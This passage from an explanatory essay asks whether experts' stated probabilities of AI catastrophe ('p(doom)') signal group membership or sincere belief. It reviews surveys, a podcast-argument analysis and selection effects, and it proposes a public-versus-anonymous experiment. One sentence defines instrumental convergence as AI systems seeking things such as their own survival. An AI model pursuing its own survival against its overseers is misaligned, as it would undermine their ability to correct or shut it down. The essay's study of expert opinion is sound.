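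The two clusters could reflect tribalism, but also the fact that the beliefs in each one support each other. Someone who thinks AI will have no goals has good reason to think people can turn it off, and so to worry less. Answers to statements with a weaker logical connection are better evidence of tribalism, and these are mixed. People in industry agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.57 for safety researchers. Yet they agreed least that safety work often wastes time, averaging 1.86, against 2.14 for safety researchers. If they were just supporting their side, they should have agreed more with the statement about safety work.

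Field also found that experts who knew more about AI safety ideas tended to be more worried. One such idea is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% of the experts knew this idea at least fairly well. The correlation between knowing it and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in agreement.

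Even that may reflect who joins the field more than the effect of reading. There were probably only seven safety researchers, since their averages are all multiples of one seventh, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. If those seven scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and answers varied by a typical amount, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16. Familiarity may have had very little to do with concern in the rest of the sample.

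Field then gave people one of four short readings, including a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None had a clear effect. People whose number marks their group membership might ignore a good argument, but so might people with settled beliefs. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

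Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse people's arguments about existential risk in interviews from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. The models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory, and were then used to find the points on which the arguments differed. About 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present or past facts, and only 11% about values.

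LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether other AI systems could help people recover from a disaster.

The guests usually gave reasons for their positions, and their reasons differed on questions that evidence could help answer, which counts against the idea that their views are only slogans. But podcast guests have hours to explain themselves, and hosts tend to invite people with something to say, so the results may not apply to someone who mentions a p(doom) in passing. A person can also repeat her group's best argument without weighing it. Koçak and colleagues say they studied what people express, which may differ from their private reasoning.

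Their method also makes speakers look more thoughtful than they may be. The models assumed that speakers were trying to be coherent, and for 76% of the conclusions they had to supply at least one step that the speaker had left out. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, which suggests that the models summarised the speakers fairly but doesn't show that these arguments convinced the speakers.

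Researchers can also study signalling by looking at the community itself. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who examined the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that everyone would come to think alike. These conditions make it easier for a number to become a sign of membership, but close-knit groups of surgeons or physicists have many of the same features. A study of one community can show how ideas spread within it, but not how many members state a probability of 20% while believing 5%.

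Sorting social-media accounts into camps has the same limit. If an analyst groups accounts by what they post about AI, people with a high p(doom) will mostly end up together whether they are sincere or not. The accounts are also entirely public, so the analyst has no private answers to compare with the posts.

### How camps can differ without signalling

People often choose a group because they already share its views. Suppose 10% of AI researchers privately put the risk at 30%, and the other 90% put it at 2%. If a fifth of the worried researchers take up safety work, but only one in fifty of the others do, the average estimate will be about 17% among safety researchers and 4% among everyone else, even though nobody has changed their mind or misstated their estimate.

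Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that selection of this kind affects several groups. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor think joining a community then reinforces the beliefs people brought with them. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking people for their estimates before they join and again a few years later. If selection explains the gap, people will already give high estimates before they join.

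Members of a group also read the same essays and discuss the same experiments, so they may reach similar conclusions for good reasons. Others defer to people they trust, which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* calls fairly reasonable for people who don't have time to assess the arguments. Deference would explain why people in the eight-week collaboration expected their peers' changes of mind to affect their own estimates. Someone who defers can be sincere, and so would probably give the same answer if a researcher paid her to be accurate. But if ten people adopt one expert's estimate of 20%, their ten estimates reflect only that expert's evidence.

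Finally, people can start from different views of how the world works. Someone who expects slow change will interpret a new AI system differently from someone who compares AI to humans arriving on a continent full of large animals. Each may find the other's number so strange that it seems insincere.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread suggested instead that p(doom) is popular because it gives people an outlet for anxiety. On this view, anxiety contributes to tribalism, among other things. A frightened person who says 50% may be exaggerating without trying to impress anyone.

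### An experiment that could settle it

Yudkowsky and King have both spent a lot of time in the discussions they describe, so it is reasonable to believe them when they say some people use p(doom) to show which group they belong to. Neither measured how common this is or how much it changes the numbers people give. The claim that such signaling explains much of the gap between the camps is an inference based mostly on personal impressions and studies of party politics.

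Some evidence counts against the strongest version of the claim that these numbers mark group membership. In the eight-week collaboration, the sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would cause extinction or some other great disaster within 1,000 years, not far below the worried group's 40%. If they had been using low numbers to show which group they belonged to, they should have been reluctant to give one this high. But they were answering researchers, and might have answered differently in front of their friends.

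Researchers could test directly whether the number marks group membership by asking AI experts for the probability that AI will kill everyone by 2100. They would vary only who sees the answers, telling a random half that their answers will appear online beside their names and promising the rest anonymity. If people use the number to show which group they belong to, safety researchers should give higher numbers when named than when anonymous, and sceptics should give lower ones. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on p(doom).

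It would have to be fairly large. The answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey imply a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² ≈ 390

people in each half. They would need that many safety researchers and that many sceptics, since the two groups should move in opposite directions. Field's whole sample was 111 people.

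Even if the experiment found that safety researchers gave numbers five points higher in public than in private, this would explain only about a quarter of the gap between the collaboration's medians of 20% and 0.12%. It also would not show that the lower number was right, because someone who says 20% to please her friends but privately believes 15% could still be underestimating the risk.
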